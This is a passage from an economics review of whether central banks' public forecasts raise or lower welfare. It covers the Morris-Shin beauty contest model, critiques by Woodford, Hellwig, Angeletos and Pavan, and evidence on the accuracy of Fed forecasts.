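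Beyond the current quarter, the coefficients for inflation were typically between 1 and 1.5. They stayed close to 1 when Romer and Romer left out the years around the disinflation of the early 1980s. The staff forecast was still useful when it was a month older than the commercial one, so early access to data probably doesn't explain the advantage. Romer and Romer attribute it to the resources the Fed devotes to forecasting.

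This kind of test translates fairly easily into the model, where a person who combines an official signal with a private one should give the official signal a weight of α/(α + β). Svensson's threshold of 1/8 corresponds to a weight of 1/9, and the hurdle for publishing at r = 3/4 corresponds to a weight of 1/3. Even when r is almost 1, a weight of 1/2 is enough, so a weight near 1 is well above the level required in all of these cases.

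The benchmarks were also tougher than the model requires. Two of the three were medians of many forecasters' predictions, and a median is usually more accurate than a typical forecaster. The third came from a single company, Data Resources, Inc. That is closer to the model's "one person", but few firms know as much about the economy as one that sells forecasts. Commercial forecasts also include public information, so their accuracy overstates β.

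The Fed's advantage in forecasting inflation a year ahead did not last. D'Agostino and Whelan (2008), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, compared the staff's forecasts with the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. At that horizon, the weight on the staff forecast fell from 1.57 in 1974–91 to 0.28 in 1992–2001, when the survey's weight was 0.34. The staff's later weight was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The staff kept their advantage for the current quarter, with a weight of 0.71.

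Even where the staff lost their advantage, their forecasts were far from inaccurate enough to make publication harmful. In the later period, the staff did worst at forecasting economic growth a year ahead, with a mean squared error about 22 per cent larger than the survey's. For inflation at the same horizon, their error was still about a third smaller than the survey's.

Hoesch, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2019), in *Has the Information Channel of Monetary Policy Disappeared*, estimated from the data when the Fed staff's forecasting advantage faded. They compared staff forecasts from 1984 to 2015 with the consensus of Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a monthly survey of about 50 business economists. The staff's advantage in forecasting inflation and growth one quarter ahead weakened in the early 2000s. One of the breaks they found for inflation falls around 2002–03, close to August 2003, when the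 Fed began including guidance about future policy in its statements.

They consider the decline consistent with better communication by the Fed. If that is right, outside forecasters caught up partly because the Fed told them more. Private forecasts from those years would then contain official information, so they would be a poor guide to what people would know if the Fed were silent.

*Central Bank Forecasting*, a broader review by Binder and Sekkel, covers the Fed, the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the Bank of Canada. It also concludes that central banks' forecasting advantage appears to have weakened.

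*Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, by Chudik and Martínez García, offers the most direct comparison of accuracy. Across 318 Federal Reserve staff forecasts of consumer price inflation between 1980 and 2019, the staff's mean squared error was 1.63, against 1.58 for the Blue Chip consensus. The staff were more accurate than the consensus early in the period and generally less accurate from the early 2000s on. They were also more prone to large underestimates. In the 5 per cent of cases with the largest underestimates, inflation exceeded the staff forecast by at least 2.17 points, compared with 1.60 points for the consensus.

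Even if the consensus is treated as one person, α and β may differ more than the near-equal errors suggest, because events that nobody could have foreseen add to both errors and push their ratio towards one. Suppose, for illustration, that such events account for 1.5 of each figure. The remaining errors are 0.13 and 0.08, so the official forecast is about 1.6 times as noisy as the consensus. That is still far below eight times, but the official forecast would be too noisy to publish if r were above about 0.8.

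Chudik and Martínez García also report that a simple average of the two forecasts had a mean squared error of 1.54. If the errors had been independent, averaging would have cut it to about 0.80. The small improvement implies that the errors had a correlation of about 0.9. Unforeseeable events must account for a good part of this correlation, but the shared mistakes that Morris, Shin and Tong had in mind could also account for a good part. The consensus forecast also suggests that forecasters' errors are correlated. If 50 forecasters made independent errors, their average would be about 50 times as precise as one forecast, and no central bank could match it.

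### The misses of 2021–23

All of these studies use staff forecasts, but the projections the Fed publishes each quarter come from the officials who take part in its interest-rate meetings. The difference matters little for accuracy, since Brookings' *The Fed staff forecast vs the median FOMC forecast* found that the two performed almost identically and made highly correlated errors.

The officials' inflation projections were much too low after the pandemic. The Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025) tracks the median projection for core inflation, which excludes food and energy. In December 2020, officials expected 1.8 per cent for 2021 and 1.9 per cent for 2022, but the outcomes were 4.5 and 4.7 per cent. A year later, they expected 2.7 per cent for 2022 and 2.3 per cent for 2023, but the outcomes were 4.7 and 3.1 per cent.

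Private forecasters did no better. The table, from the same Chicago Fed analysis, shows the average size of the errors in forecasting core inflation one year ahead, in percentage points.

| Forecast | Made from late 2011 to 2019 | Made from mid-2020 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fed officials | 0.28 | 1.39 |
| Large bond dealers | 0.36 | 1.46 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 0.34 | 1.54 |

Fed officials submit their projections a little later than the others and so have newer data, which may explain their small lead. But everybody's errors grew by a factor of four or five, so the ratio of public to private precision (α/β) hardly changed. Whether an announcement does harm in Morris and Shin's model depends on that ratio. The larger errors made everyone worse off, but they are not evidence that the public would have been better off without the projections.

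Households' expectations of inflation began to rise as soon as the pandemic hit, while professional forecasters' fell. According to the Chicago Fed, the median household in the University of Michigan's survey missed consumer price inflation by an average of 2.18 points in forecasts made from April 2020 to 2023, compared with 2.57 points for economists at investment banks. Before the pandemic, the households' average miss was 1.22 points and the economists' was 0.70. Squaring the later figures gives a rough estimate of variance, which was about 1.4 times as high for the economists as for the median household. A single household would have been much less accurate than the median, so the ratio that matters in the model was probably lower still.

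Some critics of the Fed nevertheless want it to publish less. Warsh launched a review of the Fed's communications in June 2026 (Saphir 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*). Steil and Schuster (2026) argue in *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless* that officials' inflation forecasts are systematically less accurate than private ones, but the Chicago Fed's figures for 2011–23 do not support that claim.

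Their other criticism is better. They show that the median projection for inflation two or three years ahead is almost always very close to the Fed's 2 per cent target. In quiet years such a projection has small errors and would score as highly precise, yet it contains almost nothing people did not already know. Morris and Shin's model can't capture this, because people in it start with no view about θ. A low forecast error is therefore weak evidence that an announcement is informative. But because a projection that merely repeats the target adds so little to what people know, it is also unlikely to do the kind of harm Morris and Shin describe.

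The errors also persisted. Money and Banking's *Warsh's Communications Dilemma* (2026) describes how the projections trailed inflation meeting after meeting in 2021 and later overshot it. In the model, the official error averages zero and everyone knows its variance. If the public noticed a run of misses in one direction, it could correct for them, which would make the projections more useful than their raw errors suggest. Otherwise, the projections would mislead the public for longer. The article concludes that the Fed should disclose more, mainly so that outsiders can see how officials respond to the economy.

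### Forecasts that people act on

α is also difficult to measure because inflation and growth depend partly on what firms decide, so they are not quite the same as θ. If firms follow a forecast, it will look more accurate than it is.

In the earlier example, the bank's poor forecast had an error variance of 8, against 1 for a firm's own signal. Firms gave the forecast a weight of 1/3, so a third of any forecast error passed into the average action. Measured against the average action, the forecast has an error variance of only 3.6, while that of the firm's own signal rises to 1.9. An economist who compared the two would conclude that the forecast was less than twice as noisy as a firm's own signal, when it was eight times as noisy. This effect can't have been strong in 2021, when almost every professional forecast put inflation near 2 per cent and prices rose more than twice as fast, but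 it is harder to rule out in calmer years.

Crowe (2010), in *Testing the transparency benefits of inflation targeting*, examined how private forecasts changed when official information improved. In 11 countries that adopted inflation targets, which Crowe treats as an increase in transparency, forecasters' errors converged. The forecasters with the worst information gained most, as Morris and Shin would expect, and Crowe found no support for the idea that better public information could make private forecasts less accurate. This is reassuring about forecasters who might copy each other, but less informative about firms and traders, because in Morris and Shin's model better public information always improves people's estimates of θ, even when it makes their actions worse.

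## The case for disclosure when agreement itself is valuable

Svensson accepted Morris and Shin's measure of welfare. Other critics thought it was the weakest part of the model, because it gives agreement no value to the group. But if disagreement wastes real resources, an announcement does some good just by bringing people's actions closer together.

Woodford (2005), in *Central Bank Communication and Policy Effectiveness*, showed how much depends on this. In Morris and Shin's payoff, the matching term −r(L − L̄) compares each person's squared distance from the others with the population average. Woodford calls the subtraction of L̄ "completely unmotivated" and leaves it out:

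u = −(1 − r)(a − θ)² − rL.

Everyone behaves exactly as before, and only the measure of welfare changes.

### What disagreement costs

Let V be volatility and D dispersion. In equilibrium,

V = α / [α + β(1 − r)]² and D = β(1 − r)² / [α + β(1 − r)]².

Morris and Shin's loss is V + D. In Woodford's version, the average squared distance between two people's actions is 2D, because each of them brings a separate private error. The average loss is therefore (1 − r)(V + D) + 2rD. Dividing by 1 − r, as Morris and Shin do, gives

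V + D(1 + r)/(1 − r) = [α + β(1 − r²)] / [α + β(1 − r)]².

The derivative of this loss with respect to α is

−[α + β(1 − r)(1 + 2r)] / [α + β(1 − r)]³,

which is negative for every r between 0 and 1. A more precise announcement always helps, however poor it is to begin with. In this version, better private information always helps too.

In a case between Woodford's and Morris and Shin's, people care only about their own distance from θ and from the average action. The spread of other people's actions neither lowers each person's payoff, as it does in Woodford's model, nor raises it, as it does in Morris and Shin's. The loss is then V + D/(1 − r), which simplifies to 1/[α + β(1 − r)] and falls as either signal improves. Hellwig (2005) shows in *Heterogeneous Information and the Welfare Effects of Public Information Disclosures* that people in this case give each signal exactly the weight that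 is best for the group.

The table shows all three measures for the earlier example of a poor forecast, with β = 1, r = 3/4 and α = 1/8. Behaviour is the same in every row.

| Effect of other people's disagreement on each person | Loss | With silence | With the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gain (Morris and Shin) | V + D | 1 | 1.33 |
| None | V + 4D | 4 | 2.67 |
| A loss (Woodford) | V + 7D | 7 | 4 |

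The objection can succeed even when agreement is worth less than in the middle row. If the loss is V + cD, more precision can do harm only when c is below 1/[2(1 − r)]. With r = 3/4, that limit is 2, half the value of c in the middle row.

Woodford thought it more reasonable to count all of people's losses than to leave some out. But the new payoff, like Morris and Shin's, is an assumption. Neither payoff explains why people want to match each other, and the reason determines whether their matching benefits anyone else. Hellwig's model gives a reason for one important case, firms that set prices.

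### Firms that set prices on different information

Hellwig's economy has many firms, each the only maker of its product. Households spend all the money they hold, so the money supply determines total spending. The money supply changes at random each period, and its logarithm is the fundamental, θ. Each firm sees a private signal and a public signal of θ and then posts a price. When markets open, it must hire enough labour to meet demand at that price. Everyone also knows last period's money supply, so α here covers that knowledge as well as the announcement.

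A firm wants to charge more when it expects more spending. It also wants to charge more when its rivals do, because their customers switch to it and its costs rise as it produces more. In logarithms, and apart from a constant, the best price is

p = (1 − r)E(θ) + rE(p̄),

where p̄ is the average price. This is Morris and Shin's best-response rule, but here r comes from customers and costs. Let σ measure how readily buyers switch between products (a price 1 per cent higher loses about σ per cent of sales). If marginal cost rises in proportion to output, then r = (σ − 1)/(σ + 1). With σ = 7, r is 3/4.

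When firms' products cost the same to make, their prices differ only because of errors in their private signals. With σ = 7, a firm that charges 10 per cent less than an identical rival sells about twice as much, which makes its marginal cost about twice as high too. The economy could produce more with the same labour if the two firms split production evenly.

Hellwig finds that the welfare loss from imperfect information is proportional to

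V + Dσ/(1 − r).

V is now the volatility of output, which changes when the average price does not change as much as spending. With σ = 7, the loss is V + 28D. The table shows the effects of better public information when β = 1.

| Precision of public information (α) | Volatility (V) | Dispersion (D) | Loss (V + 28D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 13.3 |
| 1/4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.8 |

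From the first row to the second, output becomes more volatile, as Morris and Shin would predict. Volatility rises with α as long as α is below β(1 − r). But firms' prices also move closer together, which raises welfare by far more than the extra volatility lowers it. Hellwig proves that the gain exceeds the loss for any σ above 1 and any precision.

A central bank could easily overlook this benefit if it judged policy by how stable inflation and output are, as economists often do. That standard includes the volatility an announcement causes but leaves out the waste it prevents, and Hellwig shows that using it can bring back Morris and Shin's result.

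Better private information can raise the loss. Suppose α = 1. Without private signals, all firms charge the same price and the loss is 1. Private signals with precision β = 1 raise it to 1.8, because firms start to use them and their prices diverge. The loss peaks at about 2.0 when β is about 2.9. It returns to 1 only when β reaches 20, when the signals are accurate enough that firms nearly agree again. In general, a small improvement in private information raises the loss when β(1 − r) is below α(σ − 2)/σ, which is possible only if σ is above 2.

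The harm arises because a firm that relies on its private signal makes the average price harder for other firms to predict, and has no reason to take that into account. Suppose β = 1 and α = 1/4. Based on accuracy alone, firms would give public information a weight of 20 per cent, but they give it 50 per cent. A planner who could tell firms how to use their signals, but couldn't pool those signals, would choose 87.5 per cent. So firms give public information more weight than its accuracy justifies, but less than would be best for the economy.

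The firms in Hellwig's model face only one kind of shock and learn the true money supply after one period. The result could differ with other shocks or slower learning, though Woodford cites a similar result by Mauro Roca in another model of price-setting, which bases its measure of welfare on households' preferences. A central bank can also disclose part of its forecast by acting on it. In *Monetary Policy and its Informative Value* (Baeriswyl and Cornand, 2006), the bank's policy instrument both steadies the economy and partly reveals the bank's view of the economy to firms.

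### When one firm's investment raises the return on others'

Firms may also benefit from each other's investment. A charging network is worth more if carmakers build electric cars, and the cars are worth more if somebody builds the network. In *Transparency of Information and Coordination in Economies with Investment Complementarities* (2004), Angeletos and Pavan give a firm that invests k a profit of

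u = Ak − k²/2, where A = (1 − r)θ + rK.

K is average investment, and θ is how productive investment would be without any help from others. Each firm's best choice is k = E(A), so it again puts a weight of 1 − r on its estimate of θ and r on its estimate of what others will do. Here, though, a firm that invests more also raises everyone else's return. Firms ignore that benefit, so they invest less than would be best for the group, even when they all know θ exactly.

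Angeletos and Pavan first take the case in which r is below one half. Apart from a constant factor, the loss from imperfect information is then

D + (1 − 2r)V.

Volatility does relatively little harm here because a firm that invests too much alongside everyone else at least gets a higher return on its investment. If r = 0.4 and β = 1, then with no public information V is 0, D is 1 and the loss is 1. A public signal with α = 1/2 raises V to 0.41 but cuts D to 0.30, so the loss falls to 0.38.

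Agreement has value even when nobody learns anything new about θ. Suppose α rises from 1 to 1.5 while β falls from 1 to 0.5. Each firm's estimate of θ is as accurate as before, but the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.15 because more of what each firm knows is also known to the others. This suggests that officials can help by making firms less likely to interpret an existing announcement differently, even if they add no information to it.

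This result contradicts Morris and Shin less than it may seem, because a more precise announcement always helps in their model too when r is below one half. Angeletos and Pavan rule out higher values of r because the economy as a whole would then benefit from swings in investment, which would be a separate reason to want noise. Woodford and Hellwig challenge Morris and Shin more directly on whether to publish, since their results hold for values of r at which Morris and Shin find harm.

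The clearer disagreement is about private information. In Morris and Shin's model it always helps. In Angeletos and Pavan's, an improvement in it lowers welfare if r is above one third and

β < α(3r − 1)/(1 − r)².

At r = 0.4, making private information slightly more precise does harm if it is less than about 0.56 times as precise as public information. Angeletos and Pavan conclude that a government might sometimes do well to discourage firms from gathering their own information.

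They also show that adding (θ − A)K to each firm's profit recovers Morris and Shin's measure of welfare, because it exactly cancels the benefit that firms get from each other's investment. Each firm still wants to match the others, but the group no longer gains when they all match.

### Agreeing on the wrong thing

In the second half of their paper, Angeletos and Pavan make the benefit from other firms' investment large enough to produce more than one equilibrium. In this version, investing costs 1 and returns θ, plus 1 if at least half of all firms invest. Suppose θ is 0.6 and everyone knows it. Investing returns 1.6 if the others invest and 0.6 if they don't, so it is worthwhile only if the others do it too. Everyone investing and nobody investing are both equilibria, and the first is better for every firm.

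When firms rely mostly on private signals, none can be sure what the others have seen, and this uncertainty leaves only one equilibrium. A precise public signal removes much of it. Two equilibria become possible once

α√(α + β) > β√(2π).

With β = 1, this happens when α is above about 1.57 and the public signal is neither very good nor very bad. At α = 4, both outcomes are possible whenever the signal is between about 0.23 and 0.77. Firms invest if the signal is above that range and don't if it is below. As α rises further, the range widens towards the full interval from 0 to 1.

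The best policy then depends on which equilibrium firms tend to settle on. If it is the good one, full transparency is best. If it is the bad one, Angeletos and Pavan's simulations suggest that officials should stop making their information more precise at about the point where the second equilibrium appears, a policy the paper calls "constructive ambiguity". To choose between the two policies, an official would have to predict which equilibrium firms will settle on, and the model gives no way to do that. The danger of settling on the bad equilibrium is most familiar from bank runs and currency crises.

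### Where agreement may be worth nothing

Defenders of restraint can accept Hellwig's account of pricing and still say that the right measure of welfare depends on the setting. Gains and losses may cancel out among traders who try to outguess each other, as Morris and Shin assume. Angeletos and Pavan (2005), in *Efficiency and Welfare with Complementarities and Asymmetric Information*, agree that people coordinate too much in economies like Keynes's beauty contest, but that they coordinate too little when one firm's investment helps others.

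Morris and Shin don't always treat agreement as worthless either. Angeletos and Pavan mention a later model by Morris and Shin in which the players have a common interest.

It is less clear whether financial markets resemble a beauty contest. Hellwig points out that Morris and Shin appealed to Keynes's comparison without modelling an investment game. Woodford asks why a trader who already has a view of what a bond is worth should want more of it just because others are buying. The trader might think the other buyers have overpriced it, and sell. Actions would then be strategic substitutes, and traders would give the central bank's announcement too little weight.

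The answer probably depends on how long traders hold the bond. Someone who plans to keep it until it is repaid can profit from others' mistakes by selling to them. Someone who must sell next week is like the short-term traders in the model by Allen, Morris and Shin, where prices are biased towards the public signal. Despite this bias, prices can still improve as the signal does. *Listening to the Noise in Financial Markets* (2023) cites a 2008 proof by Gao that public information about fundamentals makes prices more informative even when traders have short horizons.

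*Imperfect Common Knowledge and the Information Value of Prices* (Amato and Shin, 2004) finds a drawback to public information in a similar economy of price-setting firms. Public information can displace private information in firms' decisions, so that prices reveal less of what firms know. This effect is strongest where firms compete hardest on price, which is also where price differences are most wasteful in Hellwig's model. Hellwig's firms lose nothing when prices become less informative, because they soon learn the money supply anyway. In a real economy, where firms learn more slowly, the lost information would offset some of the gain from agreement.

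### Which settings fit which model

Hellwig's model suits a forecast of inflation or total spending that firms use to set prices. It applies best where customers switch easily between similar products, because a firm that misjudges its rivals' prices then sells far too much or far too little. Angeletos and Pavan's model suits investment in new networks, or in industries that buy from each other. Morris and Shin's model suits an official opinion about share prices or an exchange rate, at least where most of the audience trades over short periods.

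Many producers fit none of these. If every wheat grower acts on the same mistaken price forecast, they all plant too much and the price collapses. If each makes a separate mistake, the errors largely cancel out. Angeletos and Pavan analyse a competitive economy like this in the 2005 paper. Greater accuracy raises welfare, but for a given level of accuracy, people do better when they share less of their error. So there can be a case for letting people read an announcement in different ways even without a beauty contest. Angeletos, Iovino and La'O later found that the lessons of the beauty contest did not apply in a business-cycle model (*Cycles, Gaps, and the Social Value of Information*, 2011).

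A central bank can rarely inform firms without also informing bond traders. Firms may use its inflation forecast to set prices that agree more closely, which saves labour. Bond traders use the same forecast to guess what other traders will do next. One trader's loss is another's gain, so the harm from this guessing depends on how much mispriced bonds change what households and companies borrow and spend.

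## The conditional view and its test for when information helps

People choose their actions by the same rule in Morris and Shin's beauty contest, Hellwig's price-setting economy and the 2004 investment model, but a more precise announcement can do harm only in the beauty contest. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, explained the difference with a payoff general enough to cover all three models. They compared how people use their information with how they would use it if each cared about everyone's payoff. The value of an announcement depends largely on the gap between these two uses.

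### What people want and what would be best

Each of a very large number of similar people picks an action, a. The payoff depends on that action, on the average action ā, on the variance of actions across people, s², and on the fundamental, θ. Angeletos and Pavan assume that the payoff is quadratic. If we scale it so that people who all know θ choose a = θ, it is

u = −a² + 2(1 − r)aθ + 2raā + gā² + hs² + (terms in āθ, ā and θ).

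Only the first three terms contain the person's own action. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = (1 − r)E(θ) + rE(ā), the rule from the beauty contest. So r is the effect of other people's actions on the marginal benefit of a, divided by the rate at which that marginal benefit falls as a rises. People give the public signal a weight of α/[α + β(1 − r)], where α now covers everything they know in common, including any shared prior belief about θ.

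The numbers g and h affect everyone's payoff but not behaviour, since no single person can change the average action or the variance. If g is negative, swings in the average action hurt people, and if h is negative, differences among other people's actions hurt them. In Morris and Shin's payoff, g = −r and h = r. In Woodford's version both are −r, and in the 2004 investment model both are zero.

The benchmark for the best outcome is again a planner who can tell people how to use their signals but can't pool those signals. Angeletos and Pavan compare this to a team that meets before anyone has learned anything, agrees on a rule and sticks to it. Information stays as scattered as before, so if people depart from the planner's rule, it must be because of their incentives.

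Averaging u over everyone turns a² into ā² + s². If people respond correctly to θ when they know it, the loss from imperfect information is therefore

(1 − 2r − g)V + (1 − h)D,

where V is volatility and D is dispersion. Dividing by 1 − h gives (1 − r*)V + D, with

r* = 1 − (1 − 2r − g)/(1 − h).

The fraction is how harmful volatility is relative to dispersion. If the two are equally harmful, r* is zero. If volatility is only a quarter as harmful, r* is 3/4.

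When everyone gives the public signal weight w, volatility is w²/α and dispersion is (1 − w)²/β. A higher w therefore means more volatility and less dispersion. The loss is lowest at

w* = α/[α + β(1 − r*)],

which is the equilibrium weight with r* in place of r. So r* is the coordination weight people would need for their own choices to serve the group best. (A tax or subsidy could in principle give it to them.) Angeletos and Pavan prove that no other rule does better, linear or not. People overreact to the public signal if r is above r* and underreact if r is below it.

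When g and h are both zero, r* equals 2r. Matching then benefits other people as much as it benefits the person who does it, so each person takes only half of the total benefit into account.

### One forecast, several verdicts

In the earlier example of the poor forecast, β = 1, α = 1/8 and r = 3/4, and firms gave the forecast a weight of 1/3. Whether that weight is too high depends on r*.

| r* | Best weight on the forecast | At a weight of 1/3, firms | Loss with silence | Loss with the forecast | Loss at the best weight |
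|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | Overreact | 1 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | Overreact | 1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | Get it right | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | Underreact | 1 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

In the second row, firms overreact but the forecast is still worth publishing. Overreaction reduces the benefit of publishing a forecast, but publishing does more harm than good only when the overreaction is severe.

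The loss formula shows how severe it has to be. A more precise announcement does harm when

α/β < (1 − r)(2r − 1 − r*)/(1 − r*),

which is possible only if r is more than halfway from r* to 1. Publishing beats silence when α is above β(2r − 1 − r*). With r* = 0, these are Morris and Shin's condition and their hurdle rate.

A similar condition applies to private information, which does harm when

β < α(2r* − 1 − r)/(1 − r)².

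More precise private information can do harm only if r* is more than halfway from r to 1. With r = 3/4 and r* = 0.9, for example, making private signals slightly more precise does harm if they are less than 0.8 times as precise as the public signal. Public and private information can't both be harmful at the same values of r and r*, as long as people respond correctly to θ when they know it.

### Accuracy and commonality

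An announcement improves everyone's estimate of θ and also makes those estimates more alike. Angeletos and Pavan separate the two effects. Accuracy is total precision, α + β. Commonality is the public signal's share of that precision, α/(α + β), which equals the correlation between two people's errors in estimating θ. A better private signal also raises accuracy but lowers commonality.

Publishing the poor forecast raises accuracy from 1 to 1.125 and commonality from 0 to 1/9. The rise in accuracy alone would have lowered the loss from 1 to 0.89 in every row of the table, so all the harm in Morris and Shin's model comes from the rise in commonality. The rise in commonality increases the loss from 0.89 to 1.33 when r* is 0, leaves it unchanged when r* is 0.5, and lowers it to 0.53 when r* is 0.9.

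For a given commonality, volatility and dispersion are both inversely proportional to accuracy. So if people would respond correctly to θ under full information, greater accuracy always helps, whatever r and r* are. Greater commonality always helps if r* ≥ r > 0 and always does harm if r* ≤ r < 0.

When r = r*, the economy uses its information efficiently, and the loss simplifies to

(1 − r)/[α + β(1 − r)].

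This falls as either signal improves. People act as the planner would tell them to, so Blackwell's argument about a single person applies to the whole group. With r = r* = 3/4, a unit of public precision is worth four times as much as a unit of private precision, since the ratio is 1/(1 − r). (The paper prints a different ratio, but its formula for the loss implies this one.)

The ratio is below one for strategic substitutes. In the wheat growers' competitive economy, farmers decide how much to plant before they know demand. The price is θ − bā and production costs a²/2, so r = −b. With b = 1, farmers treat their private signals as twice as precise as they are. Their harvests therefore differ more than accuracy alone would justify, but the planner would choose the same spread because r* is also −b. An announcement still helps these farmers, though an equal improvement in their private signals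 would help twice as much.

### When people would get it wrong even with full information

So far, people have missed the best outcome only because they don't know θ. In many economies, they would respond to θ wrongly even if they knew it. Suppose people who know θ raise their actions by 1 when it rises by 1, but an increase of 1 + φ would be best for the group. They respond too weakly if φ is positive, as firms do when they ignore how their investment benefits others, and too strongly if φ is negative.

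In one of Angeletos and Pavan's examples, the private return to investment is θ₁ + θ₂, but each unit of average investment costs everyone λθ₂. Part of the return might be sales taken from rivals. Let λ = 0.8 and suppose θ₂ rises by 1. Firms that know this invest 1 more, although 0.2 more would be best for them as a group. Firms that know nothing about θ₂ don't change their investment, so they miss the best level by 0.2 instead of 0.8. Information about θ₁ still helps them, because θ₁ adds equally to the private and social returns.

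The tipping point is φ = −1/2, because an ideal response of one half is equally far from a full response and from none. With r = r*, the loss relative to full information is proportional to

(1 + 2φ)/[α + β(1 − r)].

Both kinds of information therefore help if φ is above −1/2 and do harm if it is below. When r and r* differ, the threshold also depends on r, r*, α and β. But both kinds still help if φ is high enough and do harm if it is low enough.

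*Characterizing Social Value of Information* (Ui and Yoshizawa, 2013) gives an example in which better information can raise or lower welfare in the same game, depending on what people are unsure about. A group of n people contribute to a public good, such as a shared road. If they are unsure how much it will benefit them, better information always raises welfare. If they are unsure what a unit of contribution will cost, better information always lowers welfare when n is 3 or more. This is because each person weighs the whole cost of contributing more against only a share of the benefit. When the cost rises, the ideal fall in total contributions is only 1/n of the actual fall, so φ = 1/n − 1. With two people, φ is −1/2, and better information about the cost has no effect on welfare.

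Angeletos and Pavan thought the debate about central banks had focused too much on whether people coordinate more than they should. They suspected that the source of economic fluctuations mattered more.

### Where the earlier models and two kinds of industry fit

The table shows r* for the models discussed so far and for two kinds of industry with many small firms. In a Cournot industry firms choose how much to produce, and in a Bertrand industry they set prices. For these two industries, "welfare" means total profits and leaves out consumers. As before, σ measures how readily buyers switch between products.

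| Setting | r* | A more precise public signal | More precise private signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and Shin's beauty contest | 0 | Can harm if r > 1/2 | Help |
| Only a person's own distance from others counts | r | Helps | Help |
| Woodford's version | 2r/(1 + r) | Helps | Help |
| Hellwig's price-setting firms | 1 − (1 − r)/σ | Helps | Can harm if σ > 2 |
| Investment that benefits others (0 < r < 1/2) | 2r | Helps | Help |
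| Competitive producers (r < 0) | r | Helps | Help |
| Cournot industry (r < 0) | 2r | Can harm if r < −1/2 | Can harm if r < −1 |
| Bertrand industry (r > 0) | Above r | Helps | Can harm |

When r = 3/4, r* is 0 in the beauty contest, 0.86 in Woodford's version and 0.96 in Hellwig's economy with σ = 7. People who disagreed about central bank transparency were in effect using very different values of r*.

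The entry for investment revises an earlier result. In 2004 Angeletos and Pavan found that private information could do harm if r was above one third. Firms normally respond too weakly to θ, and better information makes them respond more strongly. The 2004 calculation left out this benefit because, as Angeletos and Pavan later noted, it took θ as given. Ui and Yoshizawa's conditions include the benefit, and under them public and private information always help.

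Angeletos and Pavan mostly gave conditions that are sufficient for information to help or harm. Ui and Yoshizawa found exact conditions for every economy of this type. Apart from a constant, they write welfare as

W = pD + qC,

where C is the whole variance of the average action, including the part that tracks θ. Better information of either kind raises C, because actions follow θ more closely, but it can lower D. When p and q are both positive, the verdict depends on the ratio (1 − r)p/q. Up to 3/2, both kinds of information always help. Between 3/2 and 2, public information can do harm. Above 2, both kinds can. In the beauty contest the ratio is 1 + r. It passes 3/2 when r passes one half and never reaches 2, which is why private information always helps there.

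If p is positive but q is zero or negative, public information always does harm. Changing the signs of both p and q reverses every result, so there are eight types of economy. In the most extreme one, any information lowers welfare.

In the Cournot industry, p equals q, so the ratio is 1 − r. Firms would earn more as a group if their outputs moved together less, but each firm ignores how its output affects the price that others receive. If r = −2, total profits are highest when there is no announcement and each firm's private signal is exactly as precise as what everyone knew beforehand.

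The effect on profits also depends on the number of firms. When firms sell the same product at constant marginal cost and demand is linear, better information about demand always raises total profits if there are two firms. With three, public information can lower profits, and with four or more, private information can too. But either kind of information raises the combined gains of firms and consumers for any number of firms. A trade association and a government could therefore reasonably disagree about publishing the same demand forecast.

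Angeletos and Pavan concluded that private information always raises profits in both industries. Ui and Yoshizawa traced this conclusion to algebraic errors. In their corrected Bertrand example, r is 0.6, and private information lowers profits when it is less than an eighth as precise as public information. Public information about demand always raises profits in this example, as Angeletos and Pavan had said.

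### What moves the economy

These models don't specify the source of fluctuations, which may matter most in central banking. Angeletos, Iovino and La'O (2016), in *Real Rigidity, Nominal Rigidity, and the Social Value of Information*, study it in a standard model of the business cycle. Firms know conditions in their local market but have to decide how many workers to hire without knowing the state of the whole economy. If total income rises, a firm can sell more, so it wants to expand when others do. But richer workers ask for higher wages, which makes the firm want to expand less. The balance between these two effects determines r, which the paper takes to be positive in the most plausible case.

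Here r* equals r for every value of r. Firms' desire to match each other is neither too strong nor too weak, so all that matters is whether they should respond to the shock.

One kind of shock changes technology. If productivity falls, output should fall too, and better-informed firms adjust better, so public and private information both raise welfare. The other kind changes firms' market power and so the markup of prices over costs. If markups rise, firms hire less even though workers are no less productive. The best response would be none, so φ is about −1 and both kinds of information lower welfare.

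Better information about markups also raises average output, which market power keeps too low. If average output is far enough below its best level, this gain outweighs the harm. Angeletos and colleagues exclude this case by assuming, as is usual, that a constant subsidy has already corrected the average.

When the model includes prices that firms must set in advance, monetary policy also matters. The central bank can steer demand so that output is the same as it would be if prices were free to adjust, and the conclusions about when information helps then stay the same. This policy is the best response to technology shocks. If the bank makes mistakes in carrying it out, information about the technology shock can also help firms foresee those mistakes and undo them.

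For markup shocks, the bank can do better by counteracting the fall in output, but only to the extent that firms did not anticipate this when they set their prices. Telling firms more about markups therefore usually does harm, because it strengthens their unwanted response and weakens the bank's ability to offset it. There are exceptions when the mix of public and private information changes.

The paper also offers a new explanation of Hellwig's result. In 2007 Angeletos and Pavan had attributed the high r* in that economy to the harm from price differences between similar products. Angeletos and colleagues attribute the gap between r and r* to the monetary policy that Hellwig assumed, in which the money supply moves at random. In Hellwig's model, a policy that reproduced the flexible-price outcome would make firms' lack of information harmless. On this reading, public information is valuable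 there because firms learn from it about disturbances that monetary policy itself causes. This is a stronger argument for a central bank to announce what it is doing than for it to publish a general forecast.

Real announcements rarely separate the shocks. A forecast of weak output could reflect poor productivity, rising markups or tight money, and Angeletos and colleagues expect its effect to combine the effects of all three. If a central bank explained the causes of the weakness it forecast, firms could respond to each separately. In this model, that would help with productivity and monetary shocks but do harm with markup shocks.

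### When people watch different neighbours

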